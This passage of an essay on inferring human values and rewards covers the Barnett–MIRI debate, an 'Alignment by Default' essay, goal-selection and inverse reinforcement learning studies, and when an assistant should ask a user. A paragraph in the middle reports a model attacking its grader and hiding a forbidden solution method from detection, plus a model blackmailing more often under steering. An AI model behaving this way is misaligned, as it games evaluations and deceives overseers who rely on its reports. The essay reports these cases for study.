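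Barnett complained that his critics were responding as if he had claimed that MIRI expected AI not to understand people, a claim he had explicitly rejected. He also thought they were raising the standard. The genie and the broom lack common sense, not superhuman ethics, and Yudkowsky himself had written that his pessimism was not about getting AI to resolve moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Barnett asked for an example of something in this area that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to propose an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want after reflection.

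One reader condensed Barnett's position into a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is just as short. The comparison is a little unfair because, as another reader pointed out, a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas developers can build a language model into the system and give it the same information. But the critic was right that a short description of where to find good judgments doesn't make an AI care about them.

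Another comment makes the same point with code lengths. A better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, including the unwanted ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values take 1,000 bits to describe in a weak model's concepts and an unwanted goal takes 990, while in a strong model's concepts they take 30 and 20. If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a goal, the unwanted goal is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable in both cases. The outcome therefore depends on whether human values are simpler to describe than other goals that would do equally well in training.

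The two sides made largely compatible claims. Barnett argued that models could report human values, and he was right. Models acquired common sense about values well before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky conceded that MIRI had not expected GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied about whether models would act on those values, which Barnett had set aside. Soares addressed action too, but he also questioned whether GPT-4's reports captured the values that would matter most.

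Neither side said much about attribution. GPT-4's ability to follow instructions comes closest to it, since GPT-4 has to infer what a user means from what the user types. But users state at least part of their goal in an instruction, while the accountant's goal has to be inferred entirely from her staying late. Barnett's value function scores outcomes, so even a perfect version might rate an evening with one's family highly without showing whether she stays late by choice.

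### Stated values and idealized values

One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most readers meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI meant what people would conclude after an idealized process of reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply stated values, and so can any passer-by. The commenter thought working out idealized values would take new concepts and moral arguments, which would be about as hard as scientific discovery and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also doubted that idealized values were a coherent idea at all.

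Barnett granted that MIRI's most ambitious project needs idealized values. But Yudkowsky had recommended building more limited systems first, such as one that cures cancer without killing patients or causing other harm. Barnett argued that ordinary human judgment helps a great deal with these systems, and that GPT-4 was therefore real progress.

This distinction also gives two standards for judging an attribution. The accountant might say that she wants to become a partner in the firm, then decide after long reflection that she had mostly wanted her father's approval. A model that attributes the ambition to her is right by the standard of her stated values but wrong by the standard of the values she would hold after reflection. Models learn from text that is full of stated values. That text also includes memoirs and letters in which people changed their minds, but no record of anyone who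 had finished reflecting. A more capable model could do more of the reflecting itself, but we would have nothing to compare its conclusions with.

### Alignment by default

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* goes further than Barnett and argues that training on human text also shapes how models act. To predict what follows a promise, an accusation or an excuse, a model has to learn that a promise binds the speaker and that someone making an excuse accepts that a standard applies. The model therefore absorbs what the essay calls a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas such as help and harm relate. Post-training then selects from this prior, so it does not have to create values from nothing.

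The essay draws on the finding that base models predict people's moves in long games better than post-trained models do. It also draws on research in which Anthropic found patterns of activity inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model used blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic believes the model largely inherited these patterns from its training text.

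A normative prior in this sense makes some of a model's outputs more probable than others, whereas a reward prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses about what another person wants. A model could have a strong tendency to treat the accountant courteously and still be unable to infer why she is at her desk at nine.

The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges evidence that is awkward for the claim about action. In April 2026, Anthropic documented troubling behavior by its model Mythos. During one coding task, Mythos tried to attack the model that was grading its work. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares such conduct to the shortcuts of a desperate professional and says that models inherit "all of us", not the best of us. This reading is plausible, but covering up a forbidden method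 requires some grasp of which methods are forbidden, so Mythos looks like a model that knew a norm and broke it. Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference applies even if the failure looks human.

The Cosmos Institute proposes two observations that would refute its view. The first is that base models are no more likely to behave like humans under some prompts than under others. This test is very easy to pass, since base models obviously respond to how a prompt is framed. The second is that post-training aligns an agent trained without any human language, demonstrations or rewards as easily as it aligns a language model. This would be more informative, but the experiment is hard to run because such an agent couldn't understand an instruction. Neither test would show whether the inherited norms are correct, since a model trained only on the old advice books for parents would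 pass the first one just as well.

The essay also concedes that simulating norms differs from being bound by them. Being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. This gap is serious for action but matters less for attribution, because a model can understand the accountant without being good, as a novelist can. Attribution has the same difficulty as with Cartwright and Douglass, since a model that can simulate both her boss's explanation of the late evenings and her therapist's may not know which is right.

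### Grounding and extrapolation

A model can report values very well in conversation even if its words don't refer to the right things (grounding) and its concepts don't extend sensibly to new situations (extrapolation). Armstrong made his case for language models conditional on both grounding and extrapolation.

The accountant's calendar assistant shows why grounding matters. It receives door-badge records and meeting times, not sentences such as "she was longing to go home". Something has to connect the word "longing" to that data. If a developer connects it to how often she looks at the clock, the model will apply its rich understanding of longing to the wrong thing. One participant in the dispute over GPT-4 raised a similar worry that a robot that is supposed not to hurt people has to recognize them through a camera, even in a world that technology has greatly changed. The participant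 added that an AI might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

Extrapolation is difficult even for people. Before hospitals had ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon lost their heartbeat as well, so writers had little reason to say which of the two made someone dead. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped, and doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead. A model trained on earlier text could have used the word "dead" correctly in every case the writers had met, but that text would not have determined whether the word applied to this patient. Yudkowsky made the point more generally in 2008, writing that no set of training examples can fully define a category such as "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline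 cases and would have to argue about them.

This limits what Barnett's value function could do for reward inference. An interpreter that works well for office workers of the 2020s might be wrong about someone who can switch off their own tiredness. This person would feel no strain from staying at work until nine and would not show the usual signs of wanting to go home.

### The goals that people and models choose

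In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models pick goals as people do, as one might expect if models absorb human values from text. They used a game that 175 people had already played. The player, an apprentice alchemist, can try to brew any of six potions. Each recipe consists of two or four ingredients in a particular order. The player has to discover the recipes, and knowing some helps with discovering others. After a practice round, the player has 144 turns and chooses a potion and then its ingredients on each one. A surprise test follows, which includes two new potions whose recipes can be worked out from the old ones.

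People spread their efforts almost evenly over the six potions, and many cycled through them to rehearse the recipes they had found. They brewed the potion they were aiming for on 40 percent of turns and scored 64 percent on the test for the potions they had been able to practice. Molinaro and colleagues then ran five language models through a text version of the game 50 times each. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse than them on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did not match people's choices either.

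Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to matching human players. It chose easy potions about as often as people did and learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs varied far less than people did. On a combined measure, every model was farther from the nearest human player than human players were from one another. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the university students in the original experiment, barely reduced this difference. The pattern also held in versions of the task that used acrobatic moves or nonsense words instead of potions.

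A player can fill almost every flask by repeating one known recipe, so if the goal is to fill flasks, moving on to an unsolved potion is a mistake. But people kept exploring, even though they received no pay or course credit for learning recipes. Molinaro and colleagues therefore interpret the learning as largely its own reward. A reward inference method that assumed everyone shared the goal GPT-5 appeared to pursue would treat much of this curiosity as error.

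The results are evidence against using a model's own goals as a stand-in for a person's. They don't show that GPT-5 would misread people in this way, because *BehaviorBench* found that a model's own choices can be a poor guide to how well it describes people. Telling a model to answer as a student comes closer to testing prediction, but it still asks for a performance rather than an explanation. The models are also no longer the newest, and Molinaro and colleagues add that matching people's goals is not always desirable.

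### Values that no reward function fits

So far, a correct attribution has meant finding the reward function that a person has. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that in general people don't have one. If they are right, a prior over reward functions can't be correct in that sense, because every reward function it covers describes the person wrongly.

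One of their reasons is that some values can't be compared. They describe someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the options and still not consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 a year in the secure country would settle the choice, and here it plainly would not. But a reward function gives each option a number. If the numbers are equal, the $100 should decide, and if they differ, they imply a preference the person doesn't have.

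The usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, hides this problem. Suppose people in this position choose each country half the time. The formula then assigns both countries the same reward, so a machine choosing for one of these people should prefer whichever option pays a dollar more, even if that means moving the person out of a democracy.

Preferences also change. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct them by judging their options in several respects, such as honesty or beauty, and weighing those judgments in a particular context. Some changes come from learning, and a system could handle these by estimating what the person would want if better informed, but other changes leave the person no better informed. The accountant, for example, may have come to enjoy late evenings because she saw no way to avoid them. It is not obvious whether a system should serve this preference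 or the one she had before she took the job.

One reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, is that reward functions still work in narrow settings. People buying groceries or planning a trip will usually trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A prior over how much a traveler would pay to save an hour can therefore be correct in the ordinary sense.

The other reply is to use a richer description, by replacing the single number with several, allowing some options to be incomparable, or including the person's history so that keeping a promise can have value. There might then be a correct description for the prior to favor. But richer descriptions also fit more behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that without limits on what people may value over time, we can't tell from people's choices whether they have a sensible set of values or a wish for exactly the sequence of acts that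 occurred. This is the greedy decomposition again, so a richer description increases the need for a normative assumption.

They suggest an assumption of their own, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. They believe it may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. If it does, it does so by assuming from the start that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

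Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that language models may capture roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful", but think they would represent people poorly on their own. They would build that knowledge into a more structured account of how people decide. They also propose a different target for a general assistant, the standards that the people affected would agree a good assistant should meet. Such a standard might require the calendar assistant to ask before it books anything after six, whether or not the accountant has a reward function that determines what she wants from her evenings.

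## How a reward prior could be tested

Suppose an assistant sees an accountant working late and puts the chance that she wants to go home at 40 percent. Watching her work late again can't show whether this figure is right, because she would stay late whether she loves her job or can't say no to her boss. To test a reward prior, researchers need either cases where they already know the goal or an assumption under which the competing explanations predict different behavior.

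### Agents with assigned goals

One way to know an agent's goal is to assign it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open language models 24 descriptions of what to value, such as their own earnings or the environment. The models then played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, contributing money helped the partner at the player's expense. In another, both players risked a loss if they contributed too little together. In the third, both drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Moves in all three games also helped or harmed the environment.

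Up to a constant scale, the reward function was

U = θ_m [(1 − θ_a) X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq |X − Y| + θ_env E

where X is the player's earnings, Y the partner's, and E the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The planner was a Boltzmann formula with four further ways to go wrong: discounting later rounds, sometimes looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move, and choosing at random. Abels and colleagues estimated the weights and the planner together from the moves.

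The estimated weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The method easily separated selfish players from altruistic ones, but it barely distinguished assigned money weights of 1/3 and 1/2, which produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Players told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-risk game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

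The figure of 0.42 could mean that the inference failed, or that the models didn't fully adopt the goal. Abels and colleagues found that letting the weights differ from the assigned ones improved predictions of held-out moves. But better predictions don't show which explanation is right, because an error in the estimated planner can compensate for an error in the estimated goal. Weights and planners fitted in one game also usually predicted moves in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect play toward the assigned goal. This suggests that the estimates capture something stable, though that could include an error that recurs across games. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

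The same design could test a pretrained interpreter. Researchers would show it the moves but not the assigned goal, then check how much probability it gives to that goal. This test would identify an interpreter that mistakes shortsighted play for selfishness, much as the planning problems with hidden goals identified models that missed what a person wanted.

The results may not carry over to people. An experimenter can pay people to pursue a goal, but they also have goals of their own, like the players who kept looking for new potion recipes without any reward for it. A language model following a description also isn't tempted by a cigarette the way a person can be. And because the experimenter chooses the goals, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the interpreter's prior matches how common each goal is outside the laboratory.

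### Planners learned where the goal is known

Another approach is to study a person's mistakes in tasks where the goal is clear, then use the findings to infer their goals in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this approach with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

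Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version that chose with some randomness. A neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then kept the planner fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 examples. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all the agents.

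| How the network got its planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a perfect planner | 67% |
| Trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The network had 8,000 examples of behavior but recovered almost nothing about the reward, because its training did not favor planners that are good at maximizing their reward.

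Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped, but that replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network hurt performance more than learning improved it. Their full results are more mixed. For impatient agents without randomness, an exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect planning earned 96 to 97 percent of the possible reward, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the learned planner. For impatient agents with randomness, the exact calculation earned only 48 percent, compared with about 99 percent for the learned planner.

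Later work has developed the idea but has not settled whether it works for people. *Supervised Reward Inference* drops the separate planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behavior. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes learning where a particular person tends to go wrong and using this to infer that person's goals in new tasks, but the human data for the grid tasks had not yet been collected.

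Testing a pretrained model on behavior whose reward is known is more useful for ruling the model out than for confirming it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model of people can't explain their behavior when the reward is known, it can't infer the correct reward when the reward is unknown. A language model that predicts chess moves badly, even when told that both players want to win, is therefore a poor model of how people plan in chess. Passing the test shows less, because a model that predicts one activity well may not predict others. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since people have habits specific to each. People also improve with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind assume a person's policy stays the same over time.

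Even the rewards treated as known are partly assumed. Someone has to assume that the chess players wanted to win, but Armstrong sometimes didn't want to win when he played his daughter.

### Removing the suspected cause of a mistake

If a choice is a mistake, correcting the cause of the mistake should change the choice. A researcher who suspects that a student starts papers late because of misjudging how long they take could show the student a record of how long the last five took. A student who wanted to finish early would probably start the next paper sooner, while one who enjoys the late rush probably wouldn't.

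With many students, this can test a prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model's prior is that 80 percent of students who miss deadlines misjudged the time and the rest like the rush. Suppose the record makes 70 percent of those who misjudged the time start earlier, and 20 percent of those who like the rush. The prior then implies that 60 percent of the students will start earlier (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). If only 30 percent do, the share who misjudged the time is 20 percent, so the model's estimate of 80 percent was far too high.

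The calculation depends on the 70 and 20 percent figures, which come from assumptions about how each group would react. It also treats the better-informed choice as reflecting what the student wants. The impossibility result applies here too, because a policy already includes what a person would do after seeing the record. Similarly, pressing X changes what Armstrong's toy agent does without revealing whether X frees or coerces it.

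Few people would object to the assumption for the student, since accurate information rarely makes people worse at getting what they want. Time pressure is a harder case, because a diner who orders steak in a hurry and salad after five minutes' thought may have corrected an impulse or may have started to feel guilty. Misleading frames raise a different problem. Patients may choose differently when a doctor says that 90 percent survive an operation than when the doctor says that 10 percent die. The doctor can give both figures, but that is also a frame.

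Some suspected causes also cannot be removed briefly. A smoker's craving may take months to fade, and by then the smoker's values may have changed too.

### Asking people, and comparing what they do, say and approve of

The researcher could also ask the student afterward, which assumes that the student knows the answer and will give it. Asking can reveal reasons that don't show in behavior, such as having waited for a co-author, but the wording of the question can shape the answer. A student may express regret when asked "Weren't you annoyed with yourself?" and pride when asked "Do you work well under pressure?" The outcome can also affect the answer, because a student who barely made the deadline may not regret a plan they would have regretted if they had missed it.

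Researchers can measure part of this problem by asking randomly chosen groups the same question in different wordings. If the answers differ, at least some of them are unreliable. Even if the answers agree, all the wordings may share a distortion, such as a reluctance to admit laziness to a stranger.

Abels and colleagues measured the preferences of three language models in two ways, without assigning them a goal, and got very different results. In separate one-off choices, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. The gap remained in the final round, where there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning can't fully explain it. People may be more consistent, and the researchers note that one-off choices like these have predicted people's behavior when real money was at stake. Still, the result is a reason not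 to check an interpreter's verdicts against a single questionnaire.

Comparing several kinds of evidence from the same person may require fewer assumptions. The student starts late, says that finishing early would be better, and approves a friend's proposal to block out next week for writing. If the student's preferences are the same in all three cases but the biases differ, what the cases have in common is evidence of the preferences. This should work best for impatience, because people are usually more patient when approving a plan than when carrying it out.

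The method fails when the same bias affects every kind of evidence. Seeing a random number could raise a buyer's bid for a keyboard, the value the buyer states, and the price the buyer approves of someone else paying. The method also fails when people approve of things for show. If a manager endorses fair hiring but hires only people of one race, the hiring could reflect a bias the manager would like to lose, or the endorsement could be insincere, so someone still has to decide which evidence counts for more.

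Researchers could test a pretrained model this way by showing it only what the student did and comparing its answer with what the student said and approved of. The model could do well just by having learned what students usually say about deadlines, so the most informative tests would use students whose remarks are unusual.

### Acting only where the models agree

Even without a decisive test, a developer can use sensitivity analysis to check how much a recommendation changes with the model and prompt. The developer can run the same inference with several models and prompts, and let the assistant act only when every run produces the same recommendation.

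It makes sense to compare the models' recommendations rather than their probabilities. One model might put the chance that the student misjudged the time at 0.6 and another at 0.95, but both could recommend a reminder. If a third model recommends saying nothing, the assistant shouldn't treat any of the three recommendations as settled.

The check is more informative when the models differ in ways that could affect the verdict, such as their training corpus, their family, or whether they have had post-training. It can detect a verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice of model, but agreement among models, like agreement among people, doesn't rule out a shared error.

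The developer also has to decide which models to compare. If one of them used the sign-reversed decomposition, the models would never agree on a useful recommendation. Excluding that model is sensible, but it is still a normative assumption. Waiting for the models to agree could also mean missing the deadline.

### How errors in the human model distort the reward

A wrong prior would matter less if small errors in the model of a person led to small errors in the inferred reward, as in the theorem that Hong and colleagues proved under their smoothness condition. If θ\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ' for the inferred ones, then

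E ‖θ' − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(π\* ‖ π')]

Here D measures how badly the assumed model π' predicts the person's real behavior π\*, given the true reward, in the situations the person encounters, and c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The condition roughly requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

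They also bound D for a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is 80, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play toward how these people played, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily.

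*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce an error of at least 0.5 in the inferred reward function. This error is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically, about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated, and 1 when they are reversed. Skalse and Abate compare rankings rather than the distance between the functions' values because multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing any choices, while two reward functions with tiny values can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite order.

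We can see why with an invented case based on their three-state example. Someone can take a job now, which is worth 10, or train for a year first. Training is worth 0 and the job after it is worth 12. The person multiplies rewards a year away by 0.95, so training first is worth 11.4, and the person trains. An observer wrongly assumes a factor of 0.90. Two reward functions then explain the choice equally well:

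| Reward function | Training year | Job after training | Training first, at 0.90 | Training first, at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Alternative | 90 | −88 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, it can't tell the two reward functions apart. At the person's real factor of 0.95, the alternative implies that taking the job now is better, which is the opposite of what the person wants. A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same reversal, but the rewards must be more extreme. If the observer assumed 0.949, the alternative would have to add more than about 1,300 to the training year and subtract 1,400 from the job.

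This also explains much of the conflict with Hong and colleagues. In their experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which ruled out anything like the alternative. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and they suggest that excluding some might avoid the worst errors, provided the true one is kept. A pretrained model could help, since it would presumably assign a very low probability to someone loving training and hating the job it leads to by almost exactly the same amount. But a prior that excluded odd rewards would also lead to wrong inferences about people who really have them.

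Errors about how randomly people choose are less dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong value of β in the Boltzmann formula leaves the inferred ranking of policies correct, because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly bounds how far the person's behavior falls short of what the learner expects, and the bound grows with the square of the relative error in β. By contrast, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating people's rationality can do serious harm. The results probably differ because the proof about rankings assumes unlimited data. With only a few observations, a learner that expects almost no slips will treat each choice as strong evidence of what the person wants.

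### Allowing for a stated amount of error

An observer can also avoid specifying how people go wrong and only state how far they fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who all perform a task imperfectly. For each person k, they need a number ε_k, the most regret that the person's policy could have. They then keep every reward function R that satisfies

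Reg(π_k, R) ≤ ε_k

for all the people at once. Each new person can only shrink this feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues prove that it can narrow to rewards under which the best behavior really is best, even if nobody in the data comes close to that behavior, as long as the people's strengths cover enough of the task.

They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the truly best policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, the regret barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. In a second test, five simulated users of a calculator program each knew one of its five functions. A language model trained with the new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the standard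 method.

The method has to assume that the limits ε_k are correct and that one reward function applies to everyone. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to adjust. What we can infer about the smoker depends on the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking has a regret of 0.3 if the smoker values health. A limit of 0.1 then rules out health as what the smoker values, while a limit of 0.4 leaves both health and enjoyment possible.

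A reward function that gives every action the same value, such as the zero reward, fits any behavior and also satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward function that most favors the observed people's behavior over a policy known or assumed to be much worse. That comparison is a second normative assumption, though it is easy to defend when the worse policy is to act at random.

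### When asking is cheaper than guessing

If several reward functions remain and recommend different actions, an assistant can still ask the user. Suppose the student's assistant can block out next week for writing or leave the calendar alone. If the student misjudges time, leaving the calendar alone leads to a loss of 10 because the student misses the deadline. If the student likes the late rush, blocking the week leads to a loss of 6 in free time. The right choice has no loss, and asking has a loss of 0.5 for the interruption. These numbers are invented.

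One language model gives a probability of 0.7 that the student misjudges time, and another gives 0.2. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Probability of misjudging time | Block the week | Leave the calendar | Ask, if answers are always right | Ask, if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.18 |

If the assistant had to guess, it would block the week under the first model's prior and leave the calendar alone under the second's. Asking is better than either guess under both priors as long as fewer than about 15 percent of the answers are wrong, so the assistant doesn't need to know which model is right. Above that rate, blocking the week without asking is better under the first prior, while asking is still better under the second until about 22 percent of the answers are wrong.

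The assistant therefore needs to know how often students answer such a question wrongly. Changing the wording would give a rough idea, as would checking whether students who say they misjudged the time start earlier after seeing their own records.
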